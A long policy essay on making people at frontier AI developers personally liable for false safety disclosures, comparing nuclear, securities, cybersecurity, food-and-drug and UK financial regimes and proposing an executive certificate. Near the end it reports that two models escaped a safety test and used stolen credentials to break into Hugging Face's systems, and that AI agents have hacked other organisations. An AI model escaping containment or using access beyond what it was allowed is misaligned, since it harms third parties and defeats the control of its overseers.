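Reactor operators hold personal licences, so the NRC can act against them for breaking its requirements without proving they did so deliberately. Counting all 14 would therefore exaggerate how often the agency punishes dishonesty. The ban applied to a manager at Titan Inspection who deliberately directed a radiographer to work without a second qualified person present, and the radiographer received a notice. Only two of the four cases, the Hatch technician's and one other, appear to have involved false information.

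No individual paid an NRC fine in 2024, but the same annual report describes two related cases in which criminal courts punished individuals. Two former employees of Mistras, a testing contractor, had falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants. Their sentences included two- and five-year bans from NRC-licensed work, and the NRC decided that it needed to do nothing more. Mistras agreed to corrective measures and paid no NRC penalty. An AI equivalent would be staff at an outside evaluator faking evidence that their test equipment worked.

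The NRC took 71 enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, which gives no separate figure for individuals. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* lists at least three notices under section 50.5 from that year. That is close to the NRC's 1990 forecast of fewer than five cases a year against unlicensed people. The same list includes an engineering company's president, whom the NRC barred in 2012 under the version of the information clause that applies to users of radioactive material.

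These low numbers should reassure anyone who fears that regulators would aggressively pursue engineers, but they do not show that the rule deters lying. Few people may be lying, or the NRC may be catching few of those who do. Investigations are also much more common than sanctions. In 2024 the agency's investigators found wilful misconduct in 9 cases and failed to substantiate it in 41. An AI regulator with a similar record would investigate several people for each one it sanctioned.

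### What an AI version would say

Put into plain words and adapted to AI, the two nuclear duties might read like this:

1. A frontier developer must make sure that every safety disclosure this law requires is complete and accurate in all material respects.
2. Nobody who works for a frontier developer, or who knowingly supplies it with services related to catastrophic risk, may deliberately cause it to break this law. This includes conduct that would have caused a breach if nobody had noticed.
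3. None of these people may give the regulator, the developer or its contractors information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that would matter to the regulator.
4. Under rule 2, a person acts deliberately only if they mean to do the act and know that it would break the law or the developer's own safety framework or procedures. Carelessness, honest mistakes and sincere scientific disagreements do not count under rule 2 or rule 3.
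5. The regulator may issue a public notice, impose a civil penalty, or bar the person from preparing, approving or supplying information for safety disclosures for a set time.

In the earlier example, a transparency report misstated which version of a model a laboratory had tested. If a software fault caused the error, the developer has breached rule 1, but no individual has breached a rule. The result is the same if the writer ignored a tester's warning that the versions might differ, because the personal rules do not cover recklessness. If the writer had read the laboratory's letter naming the earlier version, both the developer and the writer are liable. If a test engineer changed the version number before passing the results to an honest writer, the engineer is liable rather than the writer.

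Rule 2 would also cover the most serious case that general fraud law misses, a deliberate lie in a transparency report that no investor or customer relies on. An executive who knowingly approved the lie would have caused the developer to breach rule 1. Nobody would need to prove a loss or show that the executive had written to a government agency. A legislature could also attach rule 2 to California's broader ban on false statements, but this would increase the risk of a First Amendment challenge.

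Unlike the present state laws, rule 1 has no good-faith exception. A legislature could keep the exception for companies and still adopt the personal rules, but it would then need rule 3 as well as rule 2. If an engineer fooled everyone else at a company that had taken sensible precautions, the company might be excused, and then the engineer would not have caused a breach under rule 2. Rule 3 would still apply because the engineer had knowingly given the company false information.

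### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The NRC can effectively ban a person from the nuclear industry because almost every employer in the field needs its licence to operate. The state AI laws do not require a licence to train or release a model, so banning someone from "licensed AI activities" would have no effect.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at power reactors. A 1988 rule requires operators to give properly identified inspectors the same access as regular employees and forbids staff to announce their arrival. When it adopted the rule, the agency cited a recent case in which more than 30 managers and staff at one plant had been inattentive on duty, mainly by sleeping on watch. That plant had once announced that inspectors were present. None of the three state AI laws places a government inspector inside a developer. Inspectors can check a false survey record at a nuclear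 plant against a door log, a colleague's memory or a new measurement, but the only people who know what happened in an AI evaluation may work for the company that ran it.

Nuclear rules are also precise. A reactor's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, set limits that its operators must observe. In August 2024 the Wolf Creek plant needed to repair part of a backup pump that supplies water to its steam generators. The specifications allowed 72 hours, and the operator had to ask the NRC for permission to take 108. Everyone involved could tell when the plant would be in breach. A developer's safety framework may instead promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards once a model shows "significant" capability, and it is hard to prove that someone knowingly broke a promise like that.

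This last difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Section 50.5 treats a knowing breach of the company's own procedures as deliberate, so the relevant instructions need not come from the government. A developer's framework and test protocols could serve as those instructions where they are specific. Many safety disclosures also contain plain facts, such as whether a test took place, which model it used and how many attempts failed. These are comparable to whether the Hatch technician had entered the rooms. The nuclear approach works well for such facts but poorly for a claim that a model's overall risk is "low". It could also give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless the law required specific ones.

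The NRC also applies its deliberate misconduct rule where it has no permanent on-site inspectors. Users of nuclear materials accounted for 54 of its 73 escalated actions in 2024, and they included hospitals, a roofing company and a county road commission. The Titan manager worked for an industrial radiography firm, not a power station. The NRC can therefore apply the rule in small organisations that the government visits only occasionally, although they all need a licence or some other authorisation.

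### Attaching the duty to the filing

Supporters of the rule can reply that the duty not to lie can apply to the documents a developer files, even if it needed no licence to train the model. Once a law requires a developer to send a regulator a risk summary, anyone who knowingly puts false information in it has interfered with the regulator's work.

The NRC's own history supports this to a degree. Since 1998 its rule has covered applicants who hold no licence, and consultants who may never hold one. In *Final Rule*, the paper seeking the Commission's approval for the extension, Callan (1997) recorded the staff's view that the rule also covers people who use nuclear material without the required licence. The agency's legal argument was that its power over a person follows from the activity the person takes part in. But an applicant wants something that the NRC can refuse. A developer that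 files a quarterly summary in California is not asking for anything, so the regulator has less leverage if the summary is false.

Under a filing-based duty, a regulator could also bar a person from preparing, approving or supplying information for safety disclosures, and require developers not to use a barred person for that work. This would be a severe sanction for someone who runs evaluations for a living, but an executive could hand the approval of system cards to a colleague and keep running the company. A ban on holding any senior role at a frontier developer would affect the executive much more, but it would come close to licensing AI companies' leaders even though the companies themselves need no licence. It would also be a harsh punishment in a field with so few employers, which is a good reason to reserve it for serious and clearly proven lies.

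The system would also need legal authority and people to enforce it. The NRC could create its rule by regulation because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it unusually broad powers, and even then the industry disputed its authority over people without licences. SB 53 penalises only companies, so a Californian version of section 50.5 would need a new statute that makes individuals liable. Investigators would need the power to obtain a developer's test records and question its staff.

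## The case for making executives certify safety disclosures

The nuclear rule can be applied to a liar only after investigators have worked out who knew what. In the running example, the false claim about a biological-weapons test could have come from any of several people. Certification settles part of that question in advance by having a named executive sign a statement that the document is accurate before the developer files or publishes it. If the document turns out to be false, investigators start with the signer.

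Signing also removes the excuse of not having read the report. An executive who approved a 200-page system card in a meeting can plausibly claim never to have seen the paragraph on pathogens, but one who signed the words "I have read this report" cannot claim this without admitting to having lied when signing. The signer can still plead that subordinates lied, but this is convincing only if the signer asked them questions. Supporters therefore expect executives to ask questions before they sign, while the report is still a draft and can be corrected. They might ask which version the laboratory tested, who read its letter and where the letter is now. The evidence for this prediction comes from other industries.

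### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Senior executives at both companies said they had not known the accounts were false. The Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed American company to each sign two certificates.

The section 302 certificate accompanies every quarterly and annual report. Each officer states that:

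1. they have reviewed the report;
2. to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make it misleading;
3. to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work;
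5. they have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in those controls, and about any fraud, large or small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in them;
6. the report discloses any significant change in the controls.

The officers certify that the report is true only to the extent of their knowledge. Much of the rest of the certificate concerns their own conduct, so they can't easily plead ignorance. An officer who never opened the report cannot blame subordinates for the statement "I have reviewed it". Section 302 sets no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can sue an officer who signs a false certificate.

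Section 906 also requires the same two officers to sign a shorter certificate stating that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet those requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not define the difference between "knowing" and "wilful".

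Even so, a signature does not prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

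### What those certificates would cover at an AI developer

At a listed developer such as Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet, the certificates already cover some safety claims, though largely unintentionally. The section 302 certificate applies to the whole report, including its discussion of business risks. Suppose a company claimed in its annual report that an outside laboratory had tested the released version of its main model, but both officers knew the laboratory had tested an earlier one. If the point was material to investors, they would have signed a false certificate. A charge under section 906 would be harder because that certificate is mainly about the company's finances, though prosecutors could argue that a misleading report does not comply with the reporting rules.

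If the same sentence appears only in a system card on the company's website, neither officer has certified it. The certificates also don't cover blog posts, interviews or California's confidential risk summaries. If a private developer files no reports with the SEC, its officers sign no certificates. Even in an annual report, the test is whether a misstatement matters to investors. A botched pathogen test could have grave consequences for the public but barely affect the share price of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

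The statement about controls goes a little further because, under the SEC's rules, it covers everything a company must report, not just its accounting. A listed developer's executives therefore vouch that the company has a way to get important safety news to them. In 2023 the video-game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it had no adequate system for collecting and assessing workplace misconduct complaints for disclosure purposes. A developer whose evaluators' warnings never left their own team might face a similar charge, but again only if investors needed the information.

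Even if the remaining AI companies were listed on the stock market, extending Sarbanes-Oxley to AI would therefore require a safety certificate that covers the safety documents themselves. Materiality would have to be judged by what matters to the public and the regulator.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York already requires financial firms to report whether they followed the state's cybersecurity rules. The rules, called Part 500, apply to banks, insurers and other financial firms that the state's Department of Financial Services supervises. Under section 500.17(b), each firm must file a statement by 15 April each year, either certifying that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledging that it did not. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign the statement, as JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains.

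Signers must base the certificate on data and documentation sufficient to determine and demonstrate compliance, and the firm must keep the supporting documents for five years, according to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a summary by Big I New York, a trade association of insurance agents. An investigator who doubts a certificate can therefore ask for a particular file, and a missing file is itself a breach of the rule.

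According to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*, a firm that fell short must admit in its acknowledgement that it did not materially comply, identify every section of the regulation it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. False statements to the department are punishable in addition to the underlying security failures, and Cooley warns that the person who signs could be personally liable.

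The department added the acknowledgement when it amended the regulation in 2023. Before that, according to JD Supra, a firm could not certify compliance if it had discovered any shortfall during the year, even a minor one that it fixed quickly. An executive whose firm had installed one software patch late could not truthfully sign. AI developers would have the same problem. Their frameworks promise many tests and reviews, and their models change until shortly before release, so some step will often be late or incomplete. If executives can only certify full compliance or not certify at all, the law encourages them to sign false certificates.

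The duty applies even to very small firms. Most of Big I New York's members have no security chief, so the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. If that person also runs the agency, they sign in both places. The 92% of members who qualify for a limited exemption must still file, but only for the sections that apply to them. The chief executive of a frontier AI developer signs nothing comparable about catastrophic risk, even though the owner of a neighbourhood insurance agency must sign for its computer security.

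The same department will administer the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's new office will have the power to make rules under the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The department created its cybersecurity certificate by regulation, so it has experience with certification and could plausibly create an AI version the same way.

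The department might still need the legislature's help to require a certificate. It licenses banks and insurers but not frontier developers, and a developer could argue that the Act's list of required filings doesn't include an executive's signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the 2026 amendments, which brought New York's law closer to California's, after complaining that the original bill was too vague. Requiring a certificate that California does not would also be politically difficult because it would move the two laws apart again.

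### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring a signature in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have required developers to submit a yearly certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a regulator the bill would have created. According to the official digest, the bill would have expanded the crime of perjury.

The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a written reply in which Wiener said that good-faith mistakes, harms resulting from a model and wrong predictions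 about its performance are not perjury.

Wiener was right about the law. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. Failing to foresee how a criminal would use a model does not meet that test. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports the fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

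The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It accepted that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, but objected to what officers had to swear to. They had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm argued that such statements are inherently imprecise. An officer would have to choose which dangers to mention and how to describe them, and might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire but improbable outcome.

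The risk of conviction still seems small, because an officer who honestly thought an outcome too remote to mention has not knowingly sworn to a falsehood. But nervous executives respond more to legal advice than to conviction rates, and Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell them to include "a litany of risks to avoid legal exposure". Readers would then struggle to find the few risks that mattered. The firm cited research by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point, extra financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. That research supports the concern that padding hurts readers, but it did not study signatures and so does not show that certification causes padding.

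Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that, to its knowledge, no government had ever required software developers to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury, let alone before the products went on sale. It expected start-ups to suffer most, because they would have to hire outside lawyers for work that large companies do in-house. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from an existing covered model. The firm replied that several start-ups it funds had raised more than $100 million for training.

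Amendments of 15 August removed the perjury clause. Writing for a group that supported the bill, Calvin stated in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill now imposed no new criminal liability. Developers would submit "statements of compliance" instead of certificates, and would send them to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the proposed regulator. Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply. Brookings describes liability under that law as civil, and doubts that removing the perjury clause made much practical difference, because perjury convictions are rare.

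The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement every year, and another within 30 days of a model's first release. The legislature removed the threat of perjury but kept the imprecise content that had made the threat alarming, since the statement still had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would prove insufficient. The final text also required a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact details for any third party the officer had relied on.

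The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer had signed a false statement about a model that had caused neither, the bill would have imposed no fine on the officer or the company. The state would have had to rely on a court order or on other laws. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody ever signed one of these statements.

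### Proposals in 2026

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, proposes four main measures taken from the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies resemble the companies behind the accounting scandals that led to the Act, because outsiders know much less than insiders, incentives discourage candour, and the companies report on themselves without outside verification or personal liability for misrepresentation.

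This comparison is partly wrong, because Enron and WorldCom did have outside verification. Federal law required listed companies to have their accounts audited, and Arthur Andersen approved both companies' figures. The scandals showed that a company can mislead its auditor, or that an auditor can become too close to a paying client. This history supports executive certificates better than the preprint's argument does, because Congress required executives to sign even though auditors already had to. The claim that people at AI companies face no personal liability is also too broad, as the Kubient and Nate prosecutions show, although it is roughly true for a false system card that no investor or customer relies on.

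*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* is also mainly about harms other than the catastrophic risks that state laws cover, such as suicides linked to chatbots and hospital admissions for psychosis after using AI. Its proposal would require companies to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human, and would forbid them to shift blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. A certificate on those subjects would fall outside the state laws. A legislature could apply the same mechanism to catastrophic risk, but it would have to rewrite what the executive certifies.

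Proposals for a federal law have multiplied since then. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint by August, according to ARI (2026), an AI policy group. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's appeared on 2 June, at about the same time as a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, puts the duty to sign on outsiders.

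The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The lead auditor would sign the report and certify the results. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the organization's lead partner would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

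The developer's executives give no comparable certificate. Within 30 days of receiving an assessment, the company must send the government its own report summarising the findings, but no named executive has to sign it. The company faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report. The assessor therefore makes a more explicit promise of accuracy than the executives, who have more direct knowledge of the company's practices.

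It is also unclear how much the outsider's signature is worth. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that assess them, which gives those organizations a reason to be lenient. The bill includes licensing and conflict-of-interest rules to counter this, but it also protects a licensed organization from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A lead partner who knowingly lied to the government could still be prosecuted under section 1001. But a partner deceived by the developer would have done nothing wrong, and the bill does not require any named person at the developer to promise to tell the partner the truth.

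Financial auditors deal with this by requiring the client's managers to sign a letter confirming that they have handed over all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. A similar letter would be a modest addition to the FRONTIER Act. Executives would confirm that the people judging whether a model was dangerous had seen the evidence, without taking a position on the danger themselves.

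### A certificate that an executive could honestly sign

The objections to SB 1047 show what a certificate should avoid. No executive can truthfully swear that a frontier model is safe, because nobody knows how to test for every danger. An executive can state what they read, whom they asked, which rules the company failed to follow and who disagreed. For a transparency report, the chief executive and the head of safety evaluation might each sign the following:

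1. I have read this report and the test records listed in Annex A, and I have questioned the people named there about them.
2. To my knowledge, the report's factual statements are accurate in all material respects, and it leaves out nothing that would make them misleading.
3. According to the records I reviewed, the tests used the model versions named in the report. Annex B lists every difference I know of between those versions and the released model that could affect the results.
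4. I know of no material departure from the company's safety framework in its assessment of this model, except those in Annex C. The annex gives the reason for each one and the date by which the company will correct it.
5. I believe the report's judgments about the level of risk are the company's honest view. Annex D describes any serious disagreement that I know of among staff or outside evaluators.
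6. I have not withheld relevant information from the company's outside auditor, and I know of nobody else at the company who has.
7. I do not certify that the model is safe or that these tests would reveal every danger.

The opening statement builds on the verification details in the final version of SB 1047, and the annex of departures works like New York's acknowledgement of noncompliance. The statement about the auditor follows Sarbanes-Oxley. The law would separately have to require the company to keep the annexed records and correct any error it discovers later. A promise in the certificate to make corrections would be weak, because breaking it would not make the original statement false.

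In the running example, the certificate would require someone to look for the laboratory's letter. If Annex A lists the letter and the executive has read it, the executive knows that the laboratory tested an earlier version and cannot honestly sign without correcting the report or explaining the difference in Annex B. If the executive signs without reading the letter, they may not know that the claim about the test is false, but they know they have not read a document they claim to have read. A prosecutor may find that lie much easier to prove than one about the model. This is the main advantage of certifying process, and it partly answers the problem in Scrushy's case.

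The certificate also handles scientific disagreement better than a sworn estimate of risk would. If three evaluators think a model gives meaningful help to a weapon-maker and seven do not, Annex D has to record that three evaluators hold that view, but the chief executive does not have to decide who is right under threat of punishment. Courts would probably also be more comfortable with the certificate, because American law gives governments more room to compel statements of plain fact than opinions on contested questions.

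Annex C would give the state a signed admission that the company had broken its own framework, a breach that can itself lead to a fine in California. Companies would then be more tempted to write vague frameworks, though lower penalties for departures they admit promptly would help. Companies would also have to report some exceptions to the regulator in confidence, such as an unrepaired weakness in the protection of model weights, because publishing them could help a thief.

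Lawyers could still pad the annexes with trivial differences and hypothetical objections. Limiting the annexes to matters that could change a reader's view of the risk would reduce this but not prevent it. Signing could also become a formality, particularly at a company that releases a modified model every few weeks. A legislature might require the full certificate for new models and the quarterly risk summaries, but require only a short update for smaller changes.

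Requiring both the chief executive and the head of evaluation to sign addresses the complaint that a chief executive cannot judge a biology test. The head of evaluation understands the test, and the chief executive can delay the release if the evidence is missing. But the head of evaluation usually works for the chief executive and may feel pressure to sign. Giving the head of evaluation direct access to the board would help, as would a rule that nobody can lose their job for listing an exception. Both signers will probably also ask the people below them for sub-certifications, which would lead more staff to question the disclosure but also spread some of the fear of signing it.

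A legislature could punish a knowingly false certificate with the same prison terms as section 906. A civil fine and a ban on signing further certificates would be a more cautious start, given how new the tests are. Either penalty would apply only to the signers. It would not cover an engineer who deceived both signers by secretly changing the version number in the test log, so a state that wanted to punish the engineer would still need something like the nuclear rule.

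## The case for holding senior managers responsible without proof that they lied

The nuclear rule and the executive certificate both depend on what a person knew, so executives can reduce their legal risk by knowing less. Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer tells staff to report only problems serious enough to stop a launch. In the running example, the laboratory's letter then stays with the evaluation team, and the false claim about the biological-weapons test goes into the transparency report. The chief executive has not lied, so the nuclear rule does not apply, and they could honestly sign the certificate if the letter was not on the list of records to read. A more diligent executive who had read the letter and let the claim stand would face a ban.

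Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but prosecutors must usually show that the person already suspected the truth. In a large company, bad news may never reach senior managers, so they may have no such suspicion. Supporters of the fourth position would therefore judge a senior manager by whether they had the power to prevent the misstatement and how they used it. Several existing laws work this way and differ mainly in how a manager can avoid liability.

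### The responsible officer in food and drug law

American food and drug law has the strictest version of this rule. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship an adulterated or misbranded drug. A drug is misbranded if its label is false or misleading, so the Act already punishes one kind of misstatement about safety.

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on every count, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his convictions by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority accepted that this could be hard on an honest manager, but reasoned that Congress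 had preferred to put the risk on people who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

The court applied the same principle to a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned him about insanitary conditions in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and more evidence of them the following March. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. But largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, so the 1970 letter had given him a reason to doubt them. The jury convicted him on five counts, each carrying a $50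 fine.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that senior managers must look for violations and correct them, and above all must set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant's position carried the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the defendant failed to do so. A manager who argues in defence that they were "powerless" must produce some evidence, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager had the necessary power.

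The court said this test involves "some measure of blameworthiness", but lawyers disagree about how much. Brickey's *Criminal Liability of Corporate Officers for Strict Liability Offenses* responds to another law professor's prediction that courts would read an element of culpability into the test.

Later penalties have been much heavier than Park's. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin, which the company had falsely promoted as less addictive than its rivals. They did not admit to knowing about the false claims, but together they paid $34.5 million, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for years. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences the next year.

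Under a similar law for AI, a court could convict a chief executive over the false claim about the laboratory test even if the letter had never left the evaluation team. The chief executive could have required someone to compare every outside test with the laboratory's own account of it, and would struggle to argue that this was impossible.

### Named managers in British finance

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime has a more forgiving test. It began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold individual bankers responsible, and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work. The firm also files a statement of responsibilities describing the parts of the business that the manager is in charge of.

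If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator uses the statement to find out who was in charge. It can fine or ban that manager if they failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A manager who delegated the work to a competent person, kept checking it and followed up warning signs has a good defence. Parliament passed a harsher rule that would have required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but replaced it in 2016 before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

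Personal conduct rules also require senior managers to act with integrity and reasonable care, be open with regulators, and volunteer information that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would reasonably expect to receive.

The regulators have punished very few people under the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reported that the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine, although the regime covered almost 50,000 firms. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* found that the number of senior managers punished was still one after seven years. He was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, together fined him more than £642,000.

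A few more cases have followed. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank got adequate assurance that its main supplier was ready, but nobody accused him of lying.

Staley's second case is closer to AI safety disclosures. In 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter with two misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the letter, and a tribunal found that he was reckless in doing so. According to its 2025 list of fines, the FCA fined him £1,107,306.92 and banned him from senior management. A rule modelled on American nuclear regulation would not cover an executive who was only reckless about a misleading letter. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice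 in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a similar action against a manager at BancTrust who failed to tell the regulator about matters involving overseas authorities. The law firm sees a trend towards punishing senior managers who withhold information.

Abarca's case is unusual because it concerned only a failure of supervision. British regulators have punished senior people for misleading them, but they have rarely enforced the duty to prevent other people's mistakes.

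The FCA's overall figures are higher because they include people below senior-manager level. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* lists 13 and 18 fines on individuals, and 30 and 21 bans, for the two most recent years. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. The regulators may be right, but they are judging their own work, and a weak regime would also produce few fines.

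### False information under the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies a duty of prevention directly to false statements. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order an online service to provide information about how it protects users, and can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that the answer complies.

The company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in a material respect. The named manager then commits a separate offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence, even if they did not know the answer was false. The manager has a defence if they can show that they did not know the company had named them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

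An earlier case shows the kind of error this might cover. Ofcom asked the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, how it checked users' ages. The company replied that its software required further proof of age from anyone who looked younger than 23, but the software was set to 20. In March 2025 Ofcom fined the company £1.05 million under an older law. Like the claim about the laboratory test, this was a fact that someone could have checked before answering. Under the newer Act, a named manager would still not be liable if the whole company had only been careless, because the company's own offence requires at least recklessness.

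By the end of 2025 Ofcom had fined companies, including the message board 4chan (£20,000 for ignoring a request for information), but it had not announced the prosecution of any named senior manager. The offence is too new for that to mean much.

### Warning signs and Delaware law

Many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must oversee the main legal risks of the business. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) explains that directors can be liable if they set up no system at all for reporting such a risk, or set one up but consciously fail to monitor it. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. An officer must normally watch for warning signs in their own area and report them upwards.

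This duty is easier to satisfy than the British ones, because a person breaches it only by acting in bad faith. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a major cyberattack in 2020. Its board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which met and discussed the risk but did not report to the full board before the attack. The court dismissed the claim against the directors in 2022. In a 2025 case, the court let a claim proceed where a drug company's board had no committee for FDA compliance and no process for bringing the agency's warning letters to the directors, while violations accumulated for five years.

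A board that never heard about failed safety tests might face liability, but a board with an ineffective safety committee might not. The board committees promised in the White House Accord would help directors defend themselves at first, but would also give them warnings they could not safely ignore.

The duty is also owed to the company, not the public. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Insurers often pay, as they did when Boeing's directors settled a claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. If a false system card misled regulators but cost the company nothing, shareholders would have little to recover.

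### The campaigners of autumn 2026

Personal liability for AI executives became a popular cause after AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack that no person had directed. Two of its models had escaped from a safety test and used stolen credentials to enter some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Giorgos Tsetis made the case most relevant to safety disclosures. He co-founded Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company, and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open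 whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis founded a hair supplement company, which was subject to the same Act under which Dotterweich was convicted. He recalls that personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist, and that it stopped staff from playing down problems before they reached him. Supporters of a preventive duty hope for this result. But this is one successful founder's account of himself, and hair supplements are much easier to test than frontier models.

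Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to address hacking (Targeted News Service, 1 October). Present federal hacking law requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that this is difficult when no employee told the agent to break in. But one lawyer he interviewed said that after several such incidents, a developer can no longer plausibly say it didn't know.

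The senators would amend that law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the operator of an agent would face civil and criminal liability for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a test of negligence, although Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley described the target as reckless design. Murphy said that executives might go to jail if their products caused damage.

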